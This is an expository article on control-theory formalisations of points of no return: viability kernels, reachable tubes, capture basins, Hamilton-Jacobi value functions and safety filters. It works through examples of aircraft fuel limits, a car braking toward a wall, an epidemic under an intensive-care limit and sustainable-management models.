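# Viability kernels and reachable sets as formal models of points of no return

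## What control theory means by a point of no return

In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, a point of no return is the boundary between states from which at least one available course of action still avoids failure and states from which none does, although the failure may be hours or decades away. Control theory and a related branch of mathematics, viability theory, define this boundary exactly, and engineers can compute it for some systems before anyone gets near it. Researchers have calculated such boundaries for vehicles, climate deadlines and, more recently, language models.

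The phrase "point of no return" comes from air navigation and dates from the early 1940s. *Point of No Return (PNR)*, in the aviation-safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, defines it as the point in a flight after which the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to return to the airfield it left. Under US federal rules, reproduced on the pilots' reference site Code7700, flying beyond the point of no return is one factor in whether an airline flight needs a navigator or special navigation equipment.

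### The aviation calculation

An aircraft is patrolling open ocean and can land only at its own base. How far out it can go depends on its safe endurance E, its outbound groundspeed O and its homebound groundspeed H. E is the number of hours it can fly on the fuel in its tanks at take-off, excluding what the crew plan to keep in reserve. O and H usually differ because of wind.

The distance out equals the distance back, and the rest is algebra, as paco (2014), a contributor to the pilots' forum PPRuNe, showed in a short derivation. An aircraft that turns round after T hours has flown O × T kilometres and has E − T hours left to cover the same ground at speed H:

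O × T = H × (E − T), so T = E × H / (O + H)

Multiplying the time by the outbound speed gives the distance from base, in the form that Code7700 prints:

D = E × O × H / (O + H)

An aircraft that has 10 hours of endurance, excluding its reserve, and flies out at 500 km/h and home at 400 km/h can turn back no later than 4.44 hours into the flight, about 2,222 km from base. The flight home takes the other 5.56 hours, and the aircraft lands with only its reserve fuel left.

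Suppose the crew turn at 2,300 km, about nine minutes late. They have used 4.6 hours of fuel, and the remaining 5.4 hours take them 2,160 km, so the usable fuel runs out 140 km short of the runway. Nothing visible changed at 2,222 km. The gauges still showed more than half the usable fuel, and the aircraft flew normally for another five and a half hours. A crew watching only for signs of trouble would have found none until long after their last chance to turn.

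### States, controls and failure

Control theorists would describe this flight with a handful of terms that apply equally well to a power grid or a fishery.

The *state* is the list of quantities that, together with the controls applied from now on, determines how the system evolves. Here those quantities are the distance from base, x, and the hours of usable fuel left, q. A *control* is an action available to whoever is trying to keep the system safe, and the *control set* is all such actions, which for the crew are flying out and flying home. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present one and the control. Each hour, x grows by 500 km if the crew fly out or shrinks by 400 km if they fly home, and q falls by one either way. A *policy* is a rule that picks a control for every state, such as "turn for home when x reaches 400 × q".

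The *constraint set* contains the states that count as acceptable, and the *failure set* contains all the others. For this aircraft, failure means having no usable fuel anywhere except at base. The reserve is still in the tanks when q reaches zero, and a crew 140 km out might well get home on it, but the planners chose to count dipping into the reserve as failure, which moves the turning point closer to base.

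These terms make it easy to see why the loss is permanent. Write m for the fuel, in hours, that would remain on landing if the crew turned back now:

m = q − x / 400

At take-off m is 10 hours. Each hour outbound reduces it by 2.25 hours, 1 for the fuel burnt and 1.25 for the extra 500 km to fly home, so m reaches zero after 10 / 2.25 = 4.44 hours, the same answer as before. On the way home m stays constant, because each hour of fuel burnt shortens the remaining flight by an hour. No control in the set raises m, so once m is negative it stays negative. Until its fuel runs out, an aircraft with a negative m is in an *unviable state*, meaning that it has not failed but no available control can prevent it from failing. The states with m at zero or above make up the safe set, which viability theory calls the viability kernel.

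Current research papers set the problem up in much the same way. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) starts from the equation

dx/dt = f(x, u, d)

in which the rate of change of the state x depends on the state itself, on the control u and on a *disturbance* d, meaning an influence that the controller does not choose. The paper describes the failure set by a function that is zero or negative inside it, typically the distance to its edge with a minus sign for points within. The task is then to find every starting state from which the worst permitted disturbance can force the system into failure within a given time, no matter what the controller does. That set of doomed states is the *backward reachable tube*. For the states outside it, the paper also seeks a policy that keeps the system safe.

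In the aviation case, the obvious disturbance is wind. If the forecast homebound groundspeed is between 350 and 400 km/h, a crew who want a guarantee of getting home must plan on 350. This moves the turning point in to 2,059 km and shortens the patrol range by 163 km, even if the headwind never occurs.

### No return to where?

Pilots disagree about how much the aviation version matters. In the 1954 film *The High and the Mighty*, a navigator tells the crew of a Pacific airliner that they have just passed the point of no return. The aviation writer Barry Schiff calls the announcement meaningless in *Point of no return*, a 2021 column for AOPA, an American pilots' association. An airliner at that point is typically much closer to its destination than to its departure airport, so its crew would seldom want to turn back. Schiff would prefer that crews work out the equal time point, where continuing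 and turning back would take the same time.

The objection is right about airliners. If there is a second airfield 4,000 km out on the same track, then at 2,222 km the aircraft is 3.56 hours from that runway with 5.56 hours of usable fuel, so it passes its point of no return safely. Being unable to get back to base and being unable to land anywhere are separate failures with separate boundaries, and only the second is a disaster.

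The two converge again when the destination is remote. The UK Civil Aviation Authority covers this case in its fuel-planning guidance, *AMC7 CAT.OP.MPA.182 Fuel or energy scheme*. Roughly, a jet's destination counts as isolated if reaching the nearest adequate alternative would take more than two hours' worth of cruising fuel, including the final reserve. Under the guidance, operators of such flights should use a computerised planning system to determine the point of no return and include it in the flight plan. The aircraft must carry enough fuel to fly to that point and then either continue to the isolated airfield, with at least two hours' fuel remaining on arrival, or divert to an en-route alternative, with at least 30 minutes' holding fuel, whichever needs more. The crew therefore know before take-off where the point is, and they reach it with both options open.

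### What made the calculation possible

A line of school algebra was enough to find the turning point because six conditions held.

1. Failure had a definition. Somebody had settled what counts as being out of fuel and which runways count as home. Technical papers usually take this step as done: *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) simply assumes access to a set containing the unsafe states.

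2. The dynamics were known. The crew had reliable figures for speed and fuel burn. Planners can even allow for a fault they foresee. SKYbrary's version for a failed engine divides the available fuel by the fuel burnt per kilometre out plus the fuel burnt per kilometre back. If an aircraft with 50 tonnes of usable fuel burns 10 kg per kilometre outbound and 12.5 kg homebound, its limit is 2,222 km; if losing an engine at the turn would raise the homebound figure to 15 kg, the limit is 2,000 km. A fault nobody foresees is another matter. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus crossing the Atlantic lost its fuel through a leak that faulty maintenance had caused, and figures based on normal consumption no longer described the aircraft.

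3. The crew could read the state. They knew how far out they were and how much fuel they had. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 left for Edmonton with a dead fuel gauge and underfilled tanks, after someone had miscalculated the load, and its engines stopped midway.

4. The controls were known too. The formula assumes that a crew can fly out or fly home under power and do nothing else. Both of the airliners that ran dry glided to a runway, and everyone on board survived, so a calculation that left out gliding would have written them off too early. The opposite mistake, counting on an action that turns out not to be available, puts the boundary too far out.

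5. Nobody was working against the crew. Wind can be unkind, but it does not respond to what a pilot decides. An enemy fighter waiting on the route home would.

6. The problem was small enough to solve. Two quantities described the state. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) credits the standard method of computing such boundaries with rigorous guarantees, but warns that the cost becomes heavy when the state has many dimensions.

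The conditions matter for different reasons. Without a definition of failure, there is no boundary to look for. If the dynamics are uncertain or the state is hidden, a boundary may well exist, but nobody can say exactly where it lies or which side of it the system is on. An opponent moves the boundary inward. If the system is very large, the boundary can be well defined but impossible for any computer to calculate.

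### Where the theory came from

The oldest result is a theorem about systems that nobody controls. In May 1942 Mitio Nagumo, a mathematician at the Imperial University of Osaka, presented a short paper in German on when the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given closed set. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) made it easy to read in English and put it into modern notation. Nagumo's condition is that, for every point of the set and any tolerance however small, the set contains another point, slightly later in time, such that the average velocity between the two matches the system's own velocity to within that tolerance. Loosely, the motion must never point out of the set.

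Only the edge needs checking, since from an interior point a short enough step in any direction stays inside, as *Temporal viability regulation for control affine systems* (2018) points out. A set with a smooth edge can be described by a function that is positive inside and zero on the edge, and the test is then simply that the function is not decreasing where it equals zero. The aircraft's m is such a function. On the edge of the safe set, m holds steady if the crew fly home, which passes the test, and falls at 2.25 per hour if they fly out, which fails it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) dates the study of safety in dynamical systems to Nagumo and remarks that later researchers working on formal proofs of safety seem to have rediscovered the theorem independently.

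Nagumo also distinguished sets in which at least one solution remains from sets that no solution leaves, because the equations he studied can have several solutions from the same starting point. The later theory depends on this distinction but replaces solutions with choices of control. The first property becomes viability, meaning that some choice of control keeps the system safe, and the second becomes invariance, meaning that every choice does.

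Rufus Isaacs introduced opponents into the theory in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, where he worked on differential games, in which two players with opposed aims steer the same system. In 1971 Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes treated disturbances in a similar way. They assumed bounds on the size of a disturbance but no probabilities, and asked from which states a controller could still reach a target in the worst case. The crew planning on 350 km/h used the same reasoning.

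Viability theory began in France in 1976, when the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out to express the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* in mathematics. He represented chance as a rule that allows several possible next movements from each state, and necessity as a set of constraints that the system must never violate. He had economies and living things in mind as much as machines, and many of these systems have no single agent in charge. The central problem was to find the states from which at least one permitted evolution satisfies the constraints forever.

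From the late 1990s, Claire Tomlin, John Lygeros, Ian Mitchell and their colleagues brought these ideas into engineering. They worked on hybrid systems, whose continuous motion switches between modes, as when an autopilot switches from climb to cruise. Much of their contribution was making the boundary computable. They treated it as the set of points where a function equals zero and solved for that function numerically.

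Viability theorists usually start from the acceptable states and ask from which of them the system can remain acceptable, while reachability theorists start from the failure set and work backwards in time to find every state that leads there, called the backward reachable tube. *A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems* (2021) handles both kinds of question with one method. For a system without disturbances and with no time limit, the two approaches are directly related because the states outside the tube form the largest set in which some control can keep the system safe.

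## The set of states from which safety is still possible

A car is heading straight for a wall at speed v, with d metres to go. The state is the pair (d, v). The control is the car's braking deceleration, which ranges from zero to a maximum a. The constraint set contains every state with d ≥ 0, so the car may stop just as it touches the wall but may not go through it.

With the brakes fully on, the car stops after v/a seconds, and in that time it covers

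v × (v/a) − ½ × a × (v/a)² = v² / (2a)

Gentler braking takes it further. The driver can therefore stay out of the wall exactly when

d ≥ v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a maximum braking deceleration of 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, so at that speed the boundary of the viability kernel lies 25 m from the wall. A driver who brakes fully from 24 m still hits the wall two seconds later, at 4 m/s.

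The point of no return depends on the vehicle's speed. It is about 6 m from the wall at 10 m/s and 100 m at 40 m/s, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the extreme case of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall. With the same brakes as above, it would need 48 m to stop, and full braking over the last two metres would slow it only to about 98 km/h.

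### Kernel, tube and basin

Whether a state is "still safe" depends on both the controls that somebody might choose and the times at which something might go wrong. Most of the theory depends on whether "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀) applies to each, and in what order. A control here means a whole schedule of braking, steering or spending from now on, rather than one press of the pedal. Let x₀ be the starting state, x(t) the state at time t, and K the constraint set.

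The *viability kernel* contains the states from which some control keeps the system in K for all time:

Viab(K) = { x₀ : ∃ control, ∀ t ≥ 0, x(t) ∈ K }

The *backward reachable tube* for a time horizon T contains the states from which every control leads out of K at some time up to T:

Tube(K, T) = { x₀ : ∀ controls, ∃ t ≤ T, x(t) ∉ K }

The *capture basin* of a target Z contains the states from which some control brings the system to Z in finite time without leaving K on the way:

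Capt(K, Z) = { x₀ : ∃ control, ∃ T, x(T) ∈ Z and x(t) ∈ K for all t < T }

Roboticists call a doomed state an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* describes it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adapts the definition to aircraft among mountains by replacing controls with flyable paths. A state is then doomed if every path from it, however far extended, passes somewhere through forbidden terrain. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its safe paths must be ones it can keep flying, such as a circle.

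The viability kernel contains the states from which a system can stay safe forever, while the capture basin contains those from which it can reach a given target. A state can be in the kernel but outside the basin. LaValle gives the example of a car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. Its state is viable because it can avoid a collision by stopping and staying there, but it is outside the street's capture basin because the car cannot return to the street.

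The patrol aircraft's viability kernel is the capture basin of its base, because the aircraft cannot stay up forever and can remain safe only by landing. More generally, if the target lies within K and the system can stay in it after arriving, the whole basin lies inside the kernel, as Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) set out in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*. Without the base, the aircraft's kernel is empty, since it runs out of fuel on every flight. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* uses the word "repeller" for a set that every trajectory eventually leaves.

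### When the tube is the complement of the kernel

If no control keeps the system in K at all times, then every control takes it out of K at some time. This is the definition of the tube without the deadline. Mitchell (2007) proves in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that, with a deadline T, some control keeps the system safe up to T exactly when the starting state lies outside the tube for T.

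Being able to stay safe past any given deadline does not guarantee being able to stay safe for ever. Suppose the operator of a machine must set a dial to some whole number n, after which the machine runs for n hours and then fails. Because the dial has no top number, some setting outlasts any given deadline, so the starting state is outside every tube. But no setting lasts for ever, so the state is outside the kernel too. If the constraint set is closed and the available velocities satisfy the regularity conditions given below for the viability theorem, the states outside every tube are exactly the kernel.

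The set of states from which every control puts the system in the failure set at exactly time T, rather than by time T, can omit states from which failure is unavoidable. Mitchell's counterexample can be pictured as a boat drifting towards a band of rocks one metre wide. The crew can vary the boat's speed between 1 and 3 m/s but cannot stop or turn, so from 10 m upstream it enters the rocks whatever they do. At full speed it has passed through the band after 3.7 seconds, while at minimum speed it does not arrive until 10 seconds. Because the boat is never among the rocks at the same moment under every control, no exact-time set includes this starting point. The tube, which counts failure at any time up to T, includes it because the time of failure can depend on the control.

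*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) distinguishes two backward reachable sets. The *minimal* set contains the states from which the controller cannot avoid the target, and the *maximal* set contains those from which it can steer the system into the target. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) explains that the names describe how the control affects the set's size, since a controller trying to avoid the target makes the set as small as possible. The tube used here is the minimal kind. The maximal tube is a capture basin with a time limit if the states along the way to the target are unconstrained.

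Forward reachability starts from the system's current state and follows its trajectories to check whether any enter the failure set. This works well for proving that a system is safe for all inputs, and Mitchell shows that forward and backward methods always agree for that purpose. It is less useful for determining whether someone can still prevent a failure. For a car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the forward tube includes the wall because the driver might not brake, even though the state is viable.

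Mitchell proves that keeping only the states the system must reach under every control does not fix the problem, because the resulting set carries no information about whether a safe control exists. Suppose a car approaches a fork too fast to stop, and barriers block both branches. The car can avoid either barrier by taking the other branch, so the set contains neither barrier, even though the car will hit one of them whichever way it turns.

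*A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) proves that a forward reachable tube is also the complement of a viability kernel, in this case for the same system run backwards in time. That kernel classifies states by where they might have come from, so it is of little help to the driver.

### The tangency condition

The viability theorem replaces the seemingly impossible task of checking every control over all future time with a check at single instants, as Nagumo's condition does for systems without controls.

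F(x) denotes the set of velocities that the available controls can give the system at state x. The *contingent cone* T_K(x) is the set of directions in which the system could leave x and, to a first approximation, stay in K. More exactly, a direction w belongs to the cone if, for some sequence of positive steps h shrinking to zero, the distance from x + hw to K, divided by h, also tends to zero. At an interior point of K, every direction qualifies, while on a smooth edge only directions pointing inwards or along the edge do.

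A closed set K is *viable*, meaning that it is its own kernel, if and only if

F(x) ∩ T_K(x) ≠ ∅ for every x in K

The condition is that at every state in the set, at least one available velocity points into the set or along its edge. Nagumo's condition is the special case in which F(x) contains only one velocity. Requiring this of every available velocity gives the condition for invariance, given some extra smoothness.

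Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1995) state the theorem for Marchaud maps. In a Marchaud map, the velocities available at each state form a nonempty, closed and bounded set, and any mixture of two available velocities is also available. A tiny change of state cannot add velocities far from the existing ones, and speeds grow at most in proportion to the size of the state. A braking car meets all these conditions, but the operator's dial does not because its settings have no upper limit.

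The stretch of road in front of the wall is not viable as a whole. At d = 0 and any positive speed, every available velocity points into the wall. Cut the set down to the states with d ≥ v²/(2a) and it passes. To see this, let m = d − v²/(2a) be the distance to spare. If the driver brakes at rate b, then m changes at the rate

−v × (1 − b/a)

On the edge, where m is zero, full braking keeps m at zero and any weaker braking makes it negative. Only full braking passes the test there, but the test requires just one such control. The kernel is the largest set that passes the test, and for most systems finding it requires an algorithm rather than the short algebra used here.

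### Intact but doomed

At 24 m and 20 m/s, the car is undamaged, with good brakes and clear road in front of it, but it is already unviable, like the patrol aircraft whose crew turned back too late.

The driver's actions still matter in an unviable state. Full braking from 24 m reduces the impact speed from 20 m/s to 4 m/s, which removes 96% of the kinetic energy. The kernel doesn't capture this difference because a collision at any speed violates the constraints.

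As the car approaches the boundary, the driver has fewer safe choices. Suppose the driver can change the pressure on the pedal only once a second. At 45 m, coasting for the next second still leaves room to stop. At 34 m the driver needs at least half braking, and at 25 m only full braking is enough. A driver on the boundary can still stay safe, but only by taking a single action, with no margin for error. Heitzig and co-authors, whose classification of states comes at the end of this section, exclude the boundary from their safe regions so that a tiny disturbance cannot make a "safe" system unsafe.

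*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of remaining safe actions to make software more careful. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each state, and the paper adds a bonus for keeping that choice random. Few actions are safe near a constraint, so a program that must avoid failure has few to choose from at random and earns little bonus there. In a simulated cliff walk, giving the bonus more weight moved the program's preferred route away from the edge. The route took longer but was more robust to random errors in the program's actions. The evidence for this robustness is experimental, and the paper leaves a fuller theoretical account to later work.

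The time between crossing the boundary and failing varies widely. For the car at 20 m/s, it is at most 2.5 seconds. LaValle describes a small aeroplane flying into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. A collision may be unavoidable from the moment the plane enters, even if it can keep flying for a long time. If so, a collision is also unavoidable from any state outside the cave in which the plane can no longer avoid entering.

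Epidemics can have much longer lags. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) uses viability kernels and capture basins to study an epidemic under a limit on intensive care. As a made-up example, suppose that even under the strictest measures each case infects 1.5 others in a population without immunity, that people are infectious for ten days on average, and that hospitals can cope with at most 5% of the population infected at once. In the standard SIR model, where people move from susceptible to infected to recovered, a population with 1% infected and everyone else susceptible is already unviable. Even if the strictest measures are imposed at once and never lifted, infections pass the 5% limit after about 40 days and peak at about 7%.

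One case in a population of a million would have been enough to pass the point of no return, ignoring the possibility that the outbreak died out by chance. The hospitals would have coped for more than seven months after that point.

### What moves the boundary

The 25 m figure belongs to the car, the wall and three choices that somebody made when setting up the problem.

The boundary depends partly on what counts as failure. If the driver wants to stop with a 2 m gap, it moves out to 27 m. If bumps of up to 4 m/s are acceptable, it moves in to 24 m, and the driver who braked there has not failed. Roboticists sometimes change what counts as failure because they cannot meet the stricter standard. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* considers a robot that can see only part of an unfamiliar place where other things are moving. Nobody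 can generally guarantee that such a robot will never be in a collision, since something may run into it. The paper instead guarantees that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens, and it defines a separate class of inevitable collision states for that weaker standard.

The boundary also depends on which controls the model includes. So far the driver could only brake, but if the obstacle is a parked van, the driver could also swerve. If the car is treated as a point that can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s², and a sideways shift of 2 m clears the van, the shift takes 0.71 seconds. The car travels 14 m in that time, so the boundary moves from 25 m to 14 m, provided there is room to straighten out on the far side. Braking is the better option once the necessary shift exceeds 6.25 m, and swerving does not help against a long wall. Adding a control can move the epidemic's boundary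 too. If a new measure reduced the 1.5 infections per case to 1.2, infections in the population with 1% infected would peak at a little over 2%, and that population would be viable.

Adding a control cannot shrink the kernel, because every schedule that worked before still works. A claim that it is too late therefore depends on a list of what people could still do, and that list may be incomplete, as it was for the airliners that glided to a runway.

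The last choice is the time horizon, or how far ahead to look. For each horizon, the table gives the distance below which a car at 20 m/s is in the tube.

| Horizon | Boundary at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 9 m |
| 1 second | 16 m |
| 2 seconds | 24 m |
| 2.5 seconds or more | 25 m |

A checker that looks only one second ahead will classify a car 17 m from the wall as safe, even though the car passed the last point where it could have stopped in time 8 m earlier. Looking more than 2.5 seconds ahead doesn't change the result, because by then a braking car has either stopped or hit the wall. A system with a 40-day lag needs a horizon of at least 40 days, but it is hard to know how long the lag is without having already solved the problem. A related problem arises in robot planning, where planners normally have an action that ends the plan and could "avoid" a crash by using it just before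 impact. LaValle therefore forbids that action when working out which collisions are inevitable.

### When failure is not final

A system outside the viability kernel can sometimes return to it after violating the constraint. Driving into a wall at speed usually rules this out, but exceeding hospital capacity, though terrible, ends neither the epidemic nor the population. In the example above, infections stay above 5% for about seven weeks and then fall as susceptible people run out. If immunity lasts and the measures stay in place, infections do not pass the limit again, so the system is back in the kernel.

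A trajectory that leaves the viability kernel can return only after visiting the failure set, as Massiani and colleagues state for learning systems. If the system could get from an unviable state to the kernel without failing, a single control could take it there and keep it safe afterwards, so the state would have been viable all along.

A system can therefore have two boundaries. At least one failure is certain once it leaves the kernel, but recovery becomes impossible only when it also leaves the kernel's capture basin, calculated with no constraint on what happens along the way. Plans to exceed a climate target temporarily and then come back depend on staying inside the second boundary. People who disagree about whether a system has passed "the" point of no return may have different boundaries in mind.

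### Shelters, lakes and abysses

*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) takes this much further. It was written with the Earth system in mind, which mostly runs without human intervention. People can influence it only to a limited extent, and their efforts may lapse. The paper therefore singles out one control as the *default*, meaning what happens if nobody intervenes, and calls the others *management*. It calls acceptable states "sunny" and failed ones "dark".

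They picture a boat on a river, which drifts unless someone rows. In some stretches the current is too fast to row against. They divide the sunny states into eight regions according to where the boat can get to and whether anyone has to row.

| Region | The best that management can do |
|---|---|
| Shelter | Nothing; the system stays sunny by default |
| Glade | Reach a shelter without going through the dark |
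| Lake | Stay sunny by managing for ever, or reach a shelter through the dark |
| Backwater | Stay sunny by managing for ever; no shelter is reachable |
| Remaining sunny upstream | Go through the dark, then reach a shelter |
| Remaining sunny downstream | Go through the dark, then stay sunny by managing for ever |
| Sunny eddy | Keep alternating between sun and dark |
| Sunny abyss | Put off permanent darkness |

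A *trench* is the worst region, dark and with no way for the system to reach the sun, even briefly. An *abyss* is a region from which the system cannot avoid entering a trench.

*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2017) redefines the scheme's regions in terms of kernels and capture basins so that a computer can map them. The shelters are the kernel of the sunny states when the default is the only control. When every control is allowed, the kernel contains the shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters. The last four rows of the table are the unviable states, and the single boundary described so far runs between the fourth and fifth rows.

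If a crash is final, the car at 24 m is in a sunny abyss. The population with 1% infected is in the remaining sunny upstream, because once enough people are immune the epidemic stays under control without any measures. A single boundary puts them in the same category because both are certain to fail, but only the population can return to safety afterward, which matters a great deal when deciding what to do next.

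In a small economic model from Heitzig and colleagues, a state that exceeds a safety limit can be better than one within it, so monitoring the limit alone can mislead. A dirty technology and a clean one make the same product, and each becomes cheaper as experience with it accumulates, so by default whichever has the head start takes over. The goal is to keep use of the dirty technology under a limit, and the only management option is a subsidy that halves the clean technology's cost factor. In some states dirty production is already over the limit, but a prompt subsidy will still let the clean technology overtake it. In others dirty production is still under the limit, but the subsidy can't stop it from eventually exceeding the limit for good.

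The classification also distinguishes between states inside the kernel, which the boundary alone does not. Another of the models illustrates a lake. Two types of plant compete for a field, and each changes the soil in its own favour. The less productive type is established and, with normal harvesting, settles at 52% of the land, below the target of 65%. A harvesting quota raises this to 79% for as long as the quota lasts. Alternatively, the managers can protect the more productive type until it takes over. Normal harvesting then meets the target indefinitely, but yields are low during the changeover. Heitzig and colleagues call this choice between uninterrupted desirability and eventual safety the lake dilemma. Their example of a backwater is a "machine world" in which people control nature in every detail and can never stop, because the ecosystem that used to run itself has gone.

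Like the 25 m boundary, these regions depend on the modeller's choices. If the plant target drops from 65% to 45%, the lake becomes a shelter, since the field now meets the target without a quota. The line between default and management is also a judgement, and Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the real world is less clear-cut than their division into desirable and undesirable states. Their examples are deliberately simple, with only two variables each. They show what kinds of region can exist, but they don't establish which one the Earth is in.

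Kittel and colleagues also distinguish lakes where the system can remain indefinitely from lakes where it cannot. In the second kind, managers can still keep the system sunny forever, but unless they take the dark route to a shelter before a fixed deadline, the system drifts into a backwater from which it can never reach the shelter. This point of no return lies entirely inside the kernel, so the system can remain sunny during and after the crossing as long as management continues.

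## How the boundary is calculated, and where calculation fails

Algebra was enough for the braking car because full braking is the best response in every dangerous state. Most systems have no single best response, so engineers need another way to find the viability kernel. The *viability algorithm* starts with all the acceptable states and deletes every state from which no control leads to a remaining state. Some of the states left may lead only to deleted states, so the algorithm repeats this step until there is nothing left to delete.

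### A car on a grid

The boundary can be calculated by hand for a simplified car. Its distance from the wall, d, is a whole number of metres, and its speed, v, is 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per step. At each step the driver changes the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves forward at the new speed. A state (d, v) is acceptable if d is zero or more.

A car touching the wall at speed 2 can slow only to 1, which takes it a metre into the wall. At speed 3 it can slow only to 2, so it needs at least two metres of road. The first pass therefore deletes (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3).

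The state (2, 3) remains after that pass because a driver who brakes ends the step at (0, 2), touching the wall but not inside it. By the second pass, the algorithm has already deleted (0, 2), and holding the speed leads into the wall, so it deletes (2, 3) as well. The third pass deletes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

| Speed | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
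| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | pass 1 | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | pass 1 | pass 1 | pass 2 | safe |

The remaining states are those with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, this car's stopping distance. If a state is deleted on pass k, a driver starting there can put off the crash for at most k steps. The states deleted in the first k passes form the backward reachable tube for a horizon of k steps.

Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2018), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, write the algorithm as a recursion. In the notation used here, K is the constraint set and f(x, u) is the state that follows x under control u:

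K₀ = K

Kₖ₊₁ = { x ∈ Kₖ : ∃ u, f(x, u) ∈ Kₖ }

Every Kₖ contains the true kernel, so stopping early gives a set that may be too large. If a pass changes nothing, the set is exactly the kernel, because every state in it has a control that leads to a state in the set, and the system can therefore stay there forever. This must happen eventually if the number of states is finite. With continuous states, the passes may never end, and the sets are guaranteed to converge to the kernel only under further conditions.

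The algorithm sometimes finishes in one pass. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues applied it to hake and anchovy off Peru, where the state is the biomass of each species and the controls are the fishing efforts. A state is acceptable if both stocks are above a minimum and the fleet can take a minimum catch of each. They proved that one pass is enough if neither stock shrinks when both stocks and both catches are at their minimum. The kernel then consists of the states from which taking only the minimum catch leaves both stocks above their minimum in the next period. The proof uses the fact that, from any of these states, managers could fish both stocks down to exactly the minimum and hold them there forever.

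### The value function

The viability algorithm sorts states into safe and doomed, but a driver might also want to know how much room there is to spare. Let l(x) be the margin in state x, which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones. For the car, l is simply the distance d. The *value function* V is the smallest margin met on the best available future path up to a deadline T:

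V(x, t) = max over controls of ( min over times τ from t to T of l(x(τ)) )

Each plan has a smallest safety margin, reached at its worst moment, and V is the largest of these margins across all plans. The point of no return is where V equals zero. If V is negative, every plan leads to failure before the deadline. If V is zero or more, some control law keeps the whole trajectory safe, and *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) uses this property to certify robot movements.

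Nobody can try every plan, but V at one moment follows from V a moment later, so a computer can start at the deadline, where V(x, T) = l(x), and work backwards. In continuous time this backward step becomes the *Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality*:

min { ∂V/∂t + H(x, t), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0

H(x, t) = max over u of ∇V · f(x, u)

Here f(x, u) is the velocity of the state, as is usual in continuous time. The pieces have the following meanings.

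- ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes as the clock runs while the state stays put. It is never negative, since less remaining time means fewer chances to fail.
- ∇V · f(x, u) is the rate at which V changes because the state moves. The gradient ∇V lists how steeply V rises with each state variable.
- H, the *Hamiltonian*, is the best such rate that any control can achieve. If there is a disturbance, H assumes the worst one.
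- l(x) − V(x, t) is the gap between the present margin and the smallest margin still to come. It cannot be negative, because the present counts as one of the moments.

If the smaller of two numbers is zero, at least one of them is zero and neither is negative. When the tightest moment lies ahead, the first number is zero, and the best control keeps V constant until then. When the tightest moment is now, as it is for a car driving away from the wall, the second number is zero.

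The braking car can be used to check the equation. Let V be its distance to spare, d − v²/(2a). V does not depend explicitly on time, so ∂V/∂t = 0. Under braking at rate b, V changes at the rate ∇V · f = −v × (1 − b/a), as before. Full braking (b = a) gives the largest possible value, zero, so H = 0. The other term, l − V = v²/(2a), is never negative, so the smaller of the two is zero, as the equation requires.

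That solution applies when there is no deadline. If only s seconds remain and the car would still be moving when they end, the solution is V = d − vs + ½as². Here ∂V/∂t is v − as and H is −v + as, so they cancel again. For the car at 20 m/s with one second to go, this puts the boundary at 16 m, as before. As s grows to v/a, V settles to its value without a deadline. *CN-CBF* (2026), a paper on robots moving among moving obstacles, uses the same behaviour. It computes V backwards in time until V stops changing, then trains a neural network to reproduce the result.

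In most problems V has creases where its slope is undefined, for instance where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Mathematicians handle these with a generalised solution called the *viscosity solution*.

### The last safe action

Calculating H also gives the safest action, which is the control that attains the maximum. For the car, this is full braking. In general, the safety controller steers the system up the slope of V, away from the failure set, as *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes.

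A *safety filter* combines the boundary with this action. Another program or a person controls the system, and the filter checks each proposed action before it takes effect. If the action would take the system out of the safe set, the filter substitutes a safe one. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending such filters to generative AI. It describes the basic difficulty as actions that break no constraint when they are taken but lead to unviable states.

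For the car on the grid, holding the speed at (4, 3) is one such action. It takes the car to (1, 3), where it is undamaged and a metre short of the wall but certain to crash. A filter that looks up (1, 3) finds it deleted and brakes instead, taking the car to (2, 2). At (6, 3) the filter would not intervene, because holding the speed leads to (3, 3), where braking can still prevent a crash.

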